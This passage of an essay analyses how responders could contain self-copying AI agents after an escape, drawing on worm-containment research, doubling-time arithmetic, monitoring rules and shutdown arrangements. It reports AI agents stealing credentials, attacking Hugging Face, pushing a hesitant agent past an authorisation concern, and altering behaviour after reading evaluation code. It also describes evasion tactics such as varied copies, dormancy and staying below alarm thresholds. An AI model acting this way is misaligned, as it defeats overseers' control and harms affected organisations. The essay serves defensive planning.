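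Faster worms left much less time. At 100 attempts a second, to keep infections to 10%, blocking machines individually had to take effect within three minutes, and the filter had to take effect within 18 minutes. (Another passage gives 18 minutes as the limit for 1%, so the figure is approximate.) At 1,000 attempts a second, even the filter had to take effect within two minutes.

Moore and colleagues then used a map of the internet from July 2001 to test what would happen if only some networks took part. With the original worm and a two-hour reaction time, it made a great difference which networks these were:

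- With 75% of customer networks filtering traffic, the worm still reached more than 25% of the vulnerable machines.
- With the 20 largest internet service providers filtering, it reached a minority of them.
- With the 40 largest, it reached less than 5%.

The large providers did better because they carry other networks' traffic. The ten largest could block almost 90% of the routes between infected and vulnerable machines. But even the 100 largest left 0.3% of the routes between networks open, and a worm making 100 attempts a second could infect 18% of the vulnerable machines through them, however quickly the filters reacted.

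As in the Slammer study, Moore and colleagues concluded that defences must be automatic, and added that blocking must begin within minutes. They did not expect human administrators to intervene routinely in less than 24 hours. After Code Red, it took 16 days for most of the machines to be free of the flaw.

An AI that needs 54 minutes per attempt would allow responders more time: the limit for stopping copies individually is 3.1 hours in the faster case, about nine times the 20 minutes for Code Red. But responders may have nothing as effective as the single filter. The researchers note that a worm that changed its code every time it copied itself might need a separate filter for each infected machine. Air and colleagues found that their agents moved the weights by several methods and set up each copy differently, so a filter that recognised one copy could easily miss the next.

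### Slowing the spread until people can act

Automatic defences can also be useful even if they only slow a worm down. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) considers a company with 256 vulnerable machines among 65,536 internal addresses. The worm directs half its attempts at the company's own network and stays just below the rate that would set off the defences. If that rate is one attempt per second, the number of infected machines doubles every 8.5 minutes, and the worm takes over the company's vulnerable machines in less than two hours. At one attempt per minute, the doubling time is 8.5 hours, which gives people time to notice and act.

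A cap on outgoing traffic could similarly slow an AI's replication. If the Palisade chain moved its 54 GB file at 1 Gbit/s, cutting that speed to a tenth would add 65 minutes to each attempt. The doubling time would rise from 2.2 hours to 4.8, and responders would have almost seven hours instead of three to stop the average copy. Weaver and colleagues warn that their method has to cover the whole company, because one uncontrolled machine making ten attempts a second could try all 65,536 addresses in under two hours.

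### Copies that work together

The model so far assumes that the success rate stays the same however many copies there are. Crawley and Tanaka examine what happens if agents share discoveries and divide up the work, so that a larger group succeeds more often. They write the success rate of *N* agents as

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*)

where *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of size *N*₀ that someone has tested, and *β* measures how much extra agents help. If a small group succeeds too rarely to replace its losses, it shrinks, but a larger group of the same agents can grow. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and would need 20% to replace their losses. With a *β* of 0.035, the population grows once it has more than about 463 agents.

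If responders reduced a population of 1,000 to 400, below the threshold of 463, it would tend to keep falling even if they removed agents no faster. If they then let it grow past 463, perhaps by pausing for a few hours, they would have to remove agents faster than before to shrink it again.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and there is little evidence about the real value of *β*. They estimated values between 0.025 and 0.069 from OpenAI's published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Each estimate rests on three data points, and the test did not involve copying.

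The threshold also changes if large groups work badly together. In one version, where agents get in one another's way, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Another strong assumption is that one joint success lets every agent in the group add new agents. That could happen if the group got into a provider with thousands of free GPUs, but not if it got into a single machine.

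### Copies that differ, and copies that fail together

One slow provider can keep the population growing even if responders stop most copies quickly. Suppose they stop nine out of ten copies after one hour, but the tenth runs at a company that is slow to answer its mail. In the fastest case, the population still grows if that tenth copy lasts more than about 22 hours, because the average life then exceeds the 3.1 hours needed for growth. That 22-hour threshold would be lower if copies at the slow company mostly produced others there.

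*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models how unsafe behaviour spreads between AI agents. It accounts for differences between types of case with a table of rates, in which each entry gives the number of new cases of one type that a case of another type produces before it ends. The outcome depends on the whole table, which a single average may not represent well.

The paper treats independent failures only as a baseline, because agents with the same model version or shared prompts can fail together. The 63% chance of a survivor assumed that responders might miss each copy independently. If all 100 copies had the same weakness, and one method had a 99% chance of finding it, the chance of any survivor would be 1%, but if the method failed, all 100 would survive.

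### Copies that wait

A copy doesn't replicate while it is inactive, but it is also harder to notice. Suppose five of 100 copies go inactive for a month. Responders who disable the other 95 and see no activity for a week might think they had finished, but the population could start growing again three weeks later.

Sellke and colleagues designed a defence that would also work against worms that sometimes switch themselves off. It limits the total number of addresses each machine can contact over weeks or months, rather than the number per second, so waiting would not give a worm more attempts within that period. With a limit of 10,000 addresses, they calculate a 99% chance that Code Red would have infected fewer than 360 machines in all.

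In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that ask permission to start others. If each agent asks to start *b* more, the population dies out by itself when the approval rate is below 1/*b*. With five requests per agent, that threshold is 20%. Above it, only a fixed limit on the total number of agents contains the population.

Takashita also measured how much defenders miss if they plan from a single snapshot of a changing network. To keep two halves of the internet disconnected between September 2024 and September 2026, they would have had to block 1.5 to 1.6 times as many links as one snapshot showed. The work comes from one independent author and does not study escaped AIs. But responders working through a list of infected machines have a similar problem, because the list may be out of date by the time they finish.

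### Uneven networks

In networks with fairly even connections, an infection dies out if it spreads more slowly than a threshold rate. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks* that many networks with a few far more connected hubs have no such threshold, so an infection can persist however slowly it spreads.

Later work made this less alarming. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* adds that a slowly spreading infection would persist only at an exponentially small level. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found that networks in which a node's neighbours are also connected to one another, as on the internet, have some protection against viruses.

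For a rogue AI, the internet's wiring probably matters less than who holds which credentials, since a copy can try to contact any public address directly. An administrator's account that opens 300 machines is therefore a hub. A copy that obtained it could suddenly make many more copies than the average rate predicts, provided those machines had suitable GPUs. Responders who secured that account first would reduce the risk more than by securing 300 ordinary accounts that each opened one machine.

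### Stopping many copies with one act

Responders can sometimes stop many copies at once. If 100 copies run in five cloud accounts, with 20 in each, suspending those accounts stops them all. With a 99% chance of finding and suspending each account, the chance that any copy survives is about 5%, compared with 63% if responders had to stop each copy separately with the same odds. However, one missed account leaves 20 copies running.

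Suspending whole accounts also gives a team more time to start. If each account runs 20 copies, a team that suspends 20 accounts an hour disables 400 copies an hour. At a doubling time of 2.2 hours, it could start as late as 22 hours after the escape, compared with 13 hours for a team that stops 20 individual copies an hour. An AI could remove this advantage by running only one copy in each account, but it would then need 20 times as many accounts.

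## What can advice do during an escape, and what must it prepare beforehand?

During an escape, good advice shortens the time people spend working out what happened and choosing what to do. It can't authorize action, open another company's systems or switch off a machine. People can speed up those steps only by preparing for them, for example by testing scripts, exchanging phone numbers with providers and giving permission in advance. In the example below, a perfect adviser cuts a 30-hour response to 20 hours, while preparation without an adviser cuts it to 14.

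### What a perfect adviser would save

Suppose an adviser answers every question instantly and correctly once it has the records it needs. All the times in the table are assumptions.

| Stage | Without an adviser | With a perfect adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 6 h | 6 h |
| Identifying | 8 h | 0 |
| Deciding | 3 h | 0 |
| People check the advice | | 1 h |
| Authorising | 4 h | 4 h |
| Carrying out | 6 h | 6 h |
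| Checking the result | 3 h | 3 h |
| **Total** | **30 h** | **20 h** |

The adviser saves 11 hours of thinking, but people need an hour to check its advice before they act on it. It might also save a little time in other stages by writing the message to the hosting company, or by summarising the case on one page so that the manager can decide in ten minutes. It could not shorten the wait for the manager's plane to land or for the abuse desk to open its mail.

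The ten hours could still decide whether containment works. The carrying-out stage, when people start disabling copies, begins after 21 hours without the adviser and 11 hours with it. At the Palisade chain's pace and a 33% success rate, the number of copies doubles every 2.2 hours, so there would be about 810 copies after 21 hours and 33 after 11. A team that can disable 20 copies an hour would clear the 33 in less than two and a half hours, but it would never catch up with the 810 while the AI could still find machines.

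The same advice would change the outcome only if the number of copies took between about 1.9 and 3.2 hours to double. If it doubled faster, this team would start too late even with the adviser. If it doubled more slowly, the team would succeed without the adviser, though it would have more copies to stop than with the adviser's help.

The example also assumes that the adviser has all the records from the start. If it needed ten more logs, one after another, and a person took 15 minutes to fetch each, the fetching would add two and a half hours even if the adviser answered instantly. Permission to read the company's logs directly would remove that delay, but it would not help with records held by another company.

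### How long does checking the advice take?

Some advice is much easier to check than other advice. If the adviser reports that a file went to a certain address, the engineer can confirm it by reading one line in a log. If it reports that an agent stole 500 keys and no others, she would have to repeat the search to be sure the list is complete.

Even an adviser with a 99% chance of being right about each of the 500 keys would get five wrong on average, and the chance of it making no mistakes would be under 1%. Checking every entry may still be worthwhile. If 100 engineers shared the list and spent two minutes on each key, they would finish in ten minutes, compared with the just over two hours they took in the earlier example to work out what depended on each key.

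People under pressure may stop checking what they approve. In Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a writer recalls that the coding agent Claude Code kept asking permission to run commands the writer often did not understand. The requests became annoying, so the writer gave blanket permission for many common commands. An engineer who has to approve 500 revocations at three in the morning might do the same, leaving the decisions to the adviser.

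There is little measured evidence of how much AI speeds up a real response. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that organisations took about 30% less time to resolve security incidents after adopting an AI assistant, which is close to the one-third saving in the example. However, the study was observational, so something else may explain part of the difference, and Bono, Grana and Xu work at Microsoft, which sells such an assistant. Hugging Face's estimate that AI did days of work in hours covers only the analysis of its logs, the kind of work where an adviser should help most.

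### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders needed a reason to stop the test, and the on-call staff did not think they had one. Since the attack on Hugging Face, staff have needed a reason to let suspicious activity continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
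2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If OpenAI meets both time limits, at most an hour passes between the first sign and the pause, about as long as one hop takes in the Palisade chain. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

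On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03, so the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 unless staff had shown that the alarm was false. The agents read the 956 stored secrets more than two hours after that deadline. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because the responders might have dismissed the alarm as false. It is most useful when staff are unsure whether an alarm is real, and less useful when they are confident but mistaken about it.

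OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If "breach" means the first exposure of Hugging Face's data, the page would have come at least five hours before the agents found the 14 credentials they used in the attack. A pause within 30 minutes of the page could then have prevented the attack.

All of this is the company's own account. Two Democratic members of Congress asked for more information about the attack, but OpenAI's reply did not include a log of it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. An outside test would be better evidence than a claim about a past attack. For example, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which have been fixed, Axios reports.

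OpenAI plans to rely less on its staff's answers and is working on software that would end an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond quickly. Axios quotes its eventual goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The July attack shows why 30 minutes may be too long. When one agent paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

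The rule could prevent an escape, but it could not stop a copy already on a rented machine. The same is true of the fastest response to the summer's incidents, which came from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, then ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. It did not need to ask another company to act.

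### Preparations inside a company

An adviser can do much of its most useful work before an incident, when people have weeks to check that work instead of an hour. It can list what depends on each key, draft the scripts and point out missing phone numbers.

A credential inventory records what each key opens, which programs use it and who can replace it. Without one, even a perfect adviser has to wait while staff look for this information. In the example with 500 keys, a complete inventory could save up to two hours. The main burden is keeping it up to date, and a company that neglects this may revoke the wrong keys or miss some.

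A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. If it lasts an hour, it stops working long before a 20-hour response is over, even if nobody revokes it. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* recommends limiting each agent's credentials to its task and, where possible, to a set time. The drawback is that programs have to keep renewing their tokens, so they all lose access within an hour if the service that issues tokens breaks down.

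Short credential lifetimes don't help against a stolen signing key. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

Managers can agree in advance how much evidence each containment step requires. An unexplained transfer of more than 50 GB to an unknown address might be enough to justify disconnecting one machine, while disconnecting a data centre might require a second, independent sign. Agreeing on this beforehand could save the three hours spent deciding in the example, and it takes little more than a few meetings.

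OpenAI is developing a list of triggers of this kind, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. If such a list had been in place in May, the team that saw agents leaving notes for one another would have had to report it.

A threshold fails if it is too vague. Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let US officials step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Most of the 2026 incidents could fit that description, so officials would still have to judge which ones justified a shutdown.

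If the engineer on duty is pre-authorised to revoke certain keys, the four hours for authorising disappear. False alarms will occasionally cause an interruption, so pre-authorisation suits steps that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. It works only within the company's own systems, unless providers have agreed to the same steps in their contracts.

Governments can also obtain legal powers in advance. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to order a model withdrawn from its market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Such an order would not stop a stolen copy.

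A company needs a forensic model that it can run itself, because hosted models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs. At the A100 prices used earlier, the 13 GPUs for a 1,000 GB model cost $312 to $624 a day, or $114,000 to $228,000 a year. Renting them only after an attack is much cheaper, but there may be none available that day. The company also has to test the model on its own logs beforehand and keep it on a separate network, where intruders can't tamper with it.

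### Preparations with providers

A phone line staffed day and night, with an agreed way for callers to prove who they are, might cut the carrying-out stage from six hours to two. OpenAI's warning about Medicare sat in a public inbox for 35.5 hours because the two organisations had no such arrangement.

Drills show whether the contacts and scripts work. Eurasia Review's article on military uses of AI proposes that organisations demonstrate under stress that they can revoke an AI's authority in every process to which it has passed work, confirm from independent records that this worked, and continue essential work without the AI. It describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main screen confirms an order to stop while another agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with the checkpoint that its staff missed in July.

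A drill takes staff time and may interrupt services. It can also give false confidence if everyone knows the date in advance, since a real escape might begin on a Saturday night.

Customer identity checks slow the AI down instead of speeding people up. Suppose a provider takes a day to check each new customer, and an AI has to open a new account for every machine. Each attempt to make a copy then takes about 25 hours instead of 54 minutes. At a 33% success rate, the doubling time rises from 2.2 hours to two and a half days, which would help responders far more than the adviser's ten hours.

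The real gain would be smaller because an AI could run several copies on one account, or apply for many accounts at once and lose only a day. It would avoid the check altogether if it used a stolen account or a hijacked machine. Every honest new customer would still have to wait a day and hand over identity documents.

A developer could help providers recognise a stolen model by calculating a digital fingerprint from its weights file and giving it to them to compare with the files on their machines. A provider that found a match would know within minutes whose model it was hosting. By comparison, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed four days to discover that they were investigating the same agents.

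Changing or encrypting a model's file would defeat a simple fingerprint. A provider could instead test how a running model answers certain questions, but it would need access to its customer's program, and many customers would object to either kind of inspection. Fingerprints would work best for a model that only its developer is supposed to have. They are of little use for open-weight models such as Qwen, because they would match the files of every lawful user.

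The Center for a New American Security has proposed chips that need a licence. The issuer could stop a rogue AI by refusing to renew the licences for the chips the AI was using.

How quickly this worked would depend on how long each licence lasted. After the issuer refused to renew, a copy would run for another three and a half days on average with weekly licences that expire on different days, or another 12 hours with daily licences. In the fastest case in the previous section, responders had to stop the average copy within 3.1 hours, so licences could last no more than about six hours even if people identified every copy as soon as it started.

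With licences that short, a fault at the issuer could shut down every licensed chip in the world within six hours. Defenders would also still need to find the copies, because an AI on a hijacked machine would use the owner's valid licence until someone noticed. Chips sold before the rule took effect would need no licence, and a small model can run on a single older GPU. If enough countries required licences, they might be a serious obstacle for an AI that needs a dozen or more of the newest chips.

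With good monitoring and most of these preparations, the 30-hour response might take six and a half hours: one to notice the escape, half an hour to check the advice, two to carry it out and three to check the result. Staff would start disabling copies after an hour and a half, when there would probably be only one or two. Without the adviser, the identifying stage would again take eight hours, bringing the total to 14. On these figures, preparing would help a company more than a perfect adviser would, though having both would help most.

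### Which steps should be automatic?

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) gives different advice for accidents and for AIs that work against people. His framework covers catastrophic cases, in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. An accident might involve many AI systems that interact too fast for people to supervise. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic measures that people set up in advance and can quickly reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading, and nuclear plants use them to shut down reactors.

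Against a hostile AI, he recommends that people authorise stronger and stronger measures and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The table gives examples at his three levels of severity.

| Severity | Accident: circuit breakers | Hostile AI: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, and points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against it |
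| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure, despite catastrophic side effects |

He draws this distinction because an accident ends once someone disconnects the systems involved, whereas a hostile AI adapts. But in the first hours of an escape, responders may have only a few log entries, which won't be enough to identify which kind of case they face. A hostile AI that copies itself quickly would also leave people the least time to authorise anything. It seems better to decide whether an action needs approval by how much disruption it would cause. In both cases, disconnecting one machine can be automatic, but shutting down a region should need a person's approval.

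Gruetzemacher also recommends making society more resilient to large shutdowns, for example by protecting food and medicine supplies and adding backup power. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown that did less harm. In the earlier false-alarm example, if backup systems cut the cost of a regional shutdown from $500 million to $50 million, the chance that the alarm is real would need to be only one in 20, instead of one in two, to justify the shutdown. Officials would probably have that much evidence sooner.

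He also expects resilience to deter a hostile AI, because the AI would be less certain that a takeover could succeed. That is plausible for an AI that plans a takeover and weighs its chances, but an agent that copies itself to finish an assigned task might never consider whether a takeover could succeed.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection outside his framework and argues that a response should still work when detection is poor. This may be true of broad measures such as closing a network, but to stop one machine, people have to know which one it is. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but they can't contain a loss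 of control that they can't detect.

OpenAI's record in July supports her, since 98% of the delay came before the alert. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had evidence of suspicious behaviour but missed the warning signs. That describes June better, when the alert worked but the staff who received it let the test continue. A company that only bought better detectors could repeat that mistake.

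### Does automatic execution turn an adviser into an agent?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people would not confine AI to an advisory role for long. He reasoned that competition favours agents, because an AI that acts is more useful than one that waits for a person to approve and carry out each step. He also argued that agents become better at thinking, because they can choose what data to collect, which tools to use and how long to work on a problem.

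Both reasons apply to containment. People account for most of the delay in the 30-hour example, and an adviser that can search the logs will identify stolen keys faster than one that has to ask for each file. OpenAI's move from the 30-minute rule towards shutdowns that don't require a staff response seems to fit Gwern's prediction. Understanding AI's article quotes a similar warning from the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who wrote in 2024 that competition might force companies and governments to cut back on expensive human checks.

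In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler defended more limited systems, arguing that very capable AI could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task, while people kept control of the important decisions. He also thought people could compare answers from several systems built differently enough to make collusion difficult. During an escape, one system could list the stolen keys, a second could check the list, and ordinary software could revoke the keys both had named. Neither AI would need access to the keys themselves. Two systems trained on similar data might still overlook the same key.

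Understanding AI likewise rejects the choice between handing over control and losing the benefits of AI. It argues that many of the techniques organisations use to supervise employees, who may have goals of their own, should also work with AI agents. That is persuasive for ordinary office work, where a supervisor can usually review a decision the next day, but during an escape a day's delay could mean hundreds or thousands more copies.

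Whether pre-authorisation keeps an AI in an advisory role depends on what triggers the action. Prashanth Tondapu, who founded a software company, says that an AI that identifies a suspicious transaction provides intelligence, while one that can freeze the account exercises authority (in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*). The table applies his distinction to four ways of organising a shutdown.

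| Arrangement | What triggers the shutdown | Does the AI exercise authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An engineer accepts the adviser's recommendation | No |
| Fixed rule | A measurable event, such as a 50 GB transfer to an unknown address | No |
| Default shutdown | An AI monitor raises an alarm and nobody answers in time | Yes, but only to take steps on a fixed list |
| AI responder | The AI chooses what to stop and where | Yes, with few limits |

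When people write a fixed rule, they make the decision in advance, and ordinary software carries it out. Switching off the adviser would not affect the rule. OpenAI's planned default shutdown is different, because an AI's judgement could end a test without any person agreeing. Calling that arrangement advice-only would be misleading, even though people chose it in advance.

It may still be a good arrangement. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* argues that the main security question is now what an AI can reach and what permissions it has. A mistake by an AI monitor might waste some research time if the monitor can only stop tests on its developer's own systems, but could cause the $500 million of damage assumed earlier if it has power over a provider's region. SC Media adds that software outside the model should check its permissions,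 so that an agent can't give itself more authority because its task seems to require it.

Fixed rules would probably miss too many escapes to settle the dispute, since some agents vary their methods, as the Palisade agents did. Companies will therefore be tempted to let an AI judge what looks suspicious. A company can still limit its AI to giving advice when the steps cause little disruption and have a clear trigger. For other steps, it has to choose between waiting for a person and giving an AI some power to act.

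### False alarms, old plans and plans the AI has read

An automatic step removes the person who might have noticed a mistake such as Google's suspension of Railway's account. An intruder could also set off false alarms to cause damage or to annoy staff until they turned the system off.

A company could limit the harm to customers from an overnight false alarm by making each automatic pause end after two hours unless someone extends it. But in a real escape, this would release the AI if nobody answered the page, so the company would have to decide which error is worse.

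Plans also become outdated. If a company replaces or adds 5% of its keys each month without updating its revocation script, the script would miss about 26% of them after six months. Phone lists have the same problem, as ICANN found when it tried to reach the national registries about Conficker. Keeping plans current is a good task for an adviser, which could compare the plan with the company's current records every night and list the differences for a person to correct.

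A rogue AI might have read the plan. The agents in the July attack looked for documents about how OpenAI would judge them. Some found the research paper and public code for ExploitGym, which indicated that a correct answer counted only if the agent had reached it in the intended way. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answers. But OpenAI's internal scorer, unlike the public version, did not check the method.

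The episode suggests that an AI can change its behaviour after reading about the checks it faces, and that it can be misled if the real checks differ from the published ones. Some preparations would work even against an AI that knew about them. A stolen token still expires after an hour, and a cap on outgoing traffic still slows the transfer of a large file. Others depend on secrecy, because an AI that knew the alarm threshold could stay below it, and one that knew how responders prove their identity could impersonate them and tell a provider that the emergency was over.

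Responders can keep those details on paper or on a separate system. The adviser would have to run on the separate system too, because anyone who could read its conversations during the response could read the plan.
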